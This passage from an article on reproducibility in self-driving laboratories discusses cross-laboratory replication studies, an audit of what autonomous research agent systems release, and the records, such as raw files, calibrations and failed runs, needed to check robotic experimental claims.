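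Another kind of test changes the people but keeps the robot. King describes how two teams used the robot Eve to retest 74 published statements about how drugs affect gene activity in breast cancer cells. They found significant evidence that 43 were repeatable and that 22 held up more widely. Because both teams used Eve, an error in the robot could have affected both sets of results.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how much results differed when several closed-loop laboratories repeated one experiment. The closest is *Cross-laboratory validation of machine learning models for copper nanocluster synthesis* (2025), by Montoya-Gonzalez, González-Huerta and colleagues. They ran the same robotic protocol at two automated laboratories, Emerald Cloud Lab in Austin and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, but people chose the experiments. Copper nanoclusters are particles of a few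 to about a hundred atoms, and the team detected them by how much ultraviolet light they absorbed.

Across four batches in Austin, the absorbance of a successful sample had a standard deviation of 10–20% of its average. With Pittsburgh included, the team reports only that this figure stayed below 50%. The absorption peak was at the same wavelength at both sites, so the evidence that nanoclusters formed was much more reproducible than the size of the signal. The team suspects that the difference in signal size came from the age of the stock solutions, especially ascorbic acid, which decays in storage.

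The team had also trained models on 40 samples from Austin to predict whether nanoclusters would form, on a scale from about 0 (none) to 1. A simple linear model had a typical error of 0.131 on six new samples in Austin and 0.227 on the same six recipes in Pittsburgh. Always guessing the average would have given an error of 0.308 in Austin. If the Pittsburgh samples varied as much as the Austin ones, the model lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

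Montoya-Gonzalez and colleagues write that automation eliminated variability between instruments, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. The sites also used the same models of robot and spectrometer, the same control software and the same protocol, so the study was a good test of local conditions such as ageing chemicals but could not expose a weakness in the method itself. As King points out, a defect in shared software can produce the same false result in several laboratories.

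Zandonella (2026), in *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key*, describes four American laboratories that tested the same rhodium catalyst, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. They had agreed on the protocols beforehand but still got different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. One of the biggest causes was how hard each laboratory shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after further standardisation, though the article doesn't say how much they varied before or after. Although these laboratories were not self-driving, an agent's protocol could leave out the same detail, since data from a robot that always stirs at the same speed can't show that the speed matters.

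Sharing the code doesn't ensure that another laboratory can repeat an experiment. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) discusses work by Rauschen and colleagues, who ran the same chemical programs on four hardware set-ups in two laboratories. People still had to investigate differences in materials, drying and crystallisation, and did some steps by hand. A command to "dry the product" can run correctly on two machines and leave different amounts of solvent behind.

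### An audit of what researchers release

Most readers will never repeat an experiment, so they depend on what its authors publish. Ding and colleagues searched for work on autonomous research agents, screened 125 records and read the full papers on 24 working systems to see what each team had released or reported.

| Released or reported | Systems, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
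| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| How the authors selected their results | 16 (67%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) |
| At least one point where people stepped in | 21 (88%) |

A seed is a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices, and an execution trace is a log of what the agent did. A reader who has only the code can run the system again but can't inspect the run that produced the published result.

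The audit also found that in seven of the nine systems with a closed loop, the next step depended on the system's own score or another internal measure. For an eighth, the authors claimed a closed loop that their released material didn't demonstrate. Only CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020, used an outside check inside the loop, choosing its next experiment based on physical measurements. CAMEO predates language-model agents, so no language-model system in the sample met this standard. ChatBattery came close, but its developers made a battery material in the laboratory only to test the final candidate.

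A system can have an outside check without an open record. The audit lists no released code, prompts, seeds or traces for CAMEO, the only system whose loop passed.

These figures are weak evidence about laboratory agents in general. The sample focuses on computational research and includes only five systems from neighbouring sciences, among them ChemCrow. Only one of those five released seeds or traces. The sample also excludes the GPT-5 protein campaign, in which the measured amounts of protein did shape each new round of recipes.

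The classifications are also uncertain. A second person reclassified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first 90% of the time on released materials, but only 60% of the time on novelty checks and on the selection of results. They agreed 50% of the time on the level of autonomy, so the count of nine closed loops is especially tentative. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code runs.

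### The record behind a physical claim

Code and seeds are less useful for a physical experiment, because they can reproduce the agent's choices but not the reaction. A reader who wants to check a measured result needs at least six other things:

| Record | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw instrument files | Redo the analysis and look for signals that the agent's code ignored |
| Calibration data with dates | Recalculate the readings and look for drift |
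| Results of the controls | Check that the procedure worked on that plate and that day |
| Failed and excluded runs, with reasons | Calculate success rates from all the attempts |
| Human interventions | See what the agent did unaided, and repeat what people did |
| Rule for choosing the reported results | Judge how much luck could have contributed to the best one |

Leaving out failed runs can change a result considerably. If an agent starts 50 syntheses, 10 stop because of a fault, and 30 of the other 40 give the product, the success rate is 75% for completed runs but 60% for all attempts. The first figure is useful to a chemist who wants to know whether the reaction works, and the second to someone deciding whether to buy the robot. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns against this inflation and against the reverse mistake of recording a true negative result as a machine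 fault. The record therefore has to include the reason for each exclusion and the evidence for it.

A robot's log can list a transfer as complete when the tip picked up no liquid, so the log alone is not a sufficient record. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to look for physical failures on the OT-2, the liquid handler that Coscientist used. Emerald Cloud Lab kept an unusually full record for the nanocluster study, including video of the run, photographs of the stock solutions and samples, recent calibrations, the room's temperature and humidity, and the amounts actually dispensed. Records should also include the age of each stock solution, because it is the suspected cause of the gap between the Austin and Pittsburgh results.

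Other laboratories also have to be able to read the files. According to *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a common way to connect agents to instruments, self-driving laboratories often store their data and procedures in formats built around their own hardware. A-Lab's control software needs hand-written code for each of its 16 types of device. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes a shared format that covers units, software versions, calibration and the history of each sample, with local changes and human work recorded separately.

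Under the same proposal, a second laboratory would rerun the workflow on reference samples and check whether its results match the first laboratory's within a margin set beforehand. If the margin were not set first, and the first laboratory reported a yield of 59% while the second got 50%, people could call the results close or call them a failure, depending on whether they hoped for agreement or doubted the claim. With a preset margin of, say, five points, the nine-point difference would count as a disagreement.

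### Cost, confidentiality and shared laboratories

Repeating every experiment would cancel much of the benefit of automation, but few results need repeating. The GPT-5 protein campaign tested tens of thousands of recipes. Sending the best ten to another laboratory, along with the Stanford recipe, would add very little work. Preparing that laboratory to run them takes more work. Dai and colleagues needed more than a year of development and debugging before their robots were stable enough for the experiments they published.

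Laboratories that people can hire remotely lower the cost of repeating an experiment. Scientists can now submit an experiment to Ginkgo, receive a price and have the work done for them, as Scientific American reports. If everyone hires the same laboratory, though, their results are less independent, because its local conditions affect all of them.

Confidentiality is a harder objection, because a full record can reveal unpatented compounds, a supplier's formula or failed experiments that a competitor could then avoid, saving months of work. The drug company Recursion holds more than 50 petabytes of proprietary data and can't be expected to publish it all. But a company that makes a public claim can release the records for that claim alone, or let an outside chemist inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. If it does neither, readers should give the claim less weight. Lila Sciences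 says it developed an experimental cancer therapy at roughly 1% of the cost of the leading effort, but Scientific American notes that this is still the company's own case study.

Two publications from the summer of 2026 include records among the things the field needs to grow. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, a review published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* on 31 July says laboratories need more capacity for experiments, ways to transfer methods and trained models between sites and fields, and documentation of every stage from preparing the materials to evaluating the product. In "The Lab That Learns", published in *Science* on 20 August, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University proposes connecting instruments, robots, software and data so that laboratories can learn from each other's results and repeat fewer experiments. Scientists would still set the goals and interpret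 the evidence.

Running fewer repeats would save money, but some repeats are the only way to find out that a laboratory's readings are wrong. In a connected network, one badly calibrated instrument could mislead planners at every site. A network could guard against this by regularly sending the same few reference samples to all its members, and by having a second site reproduce any result before the others build on it.
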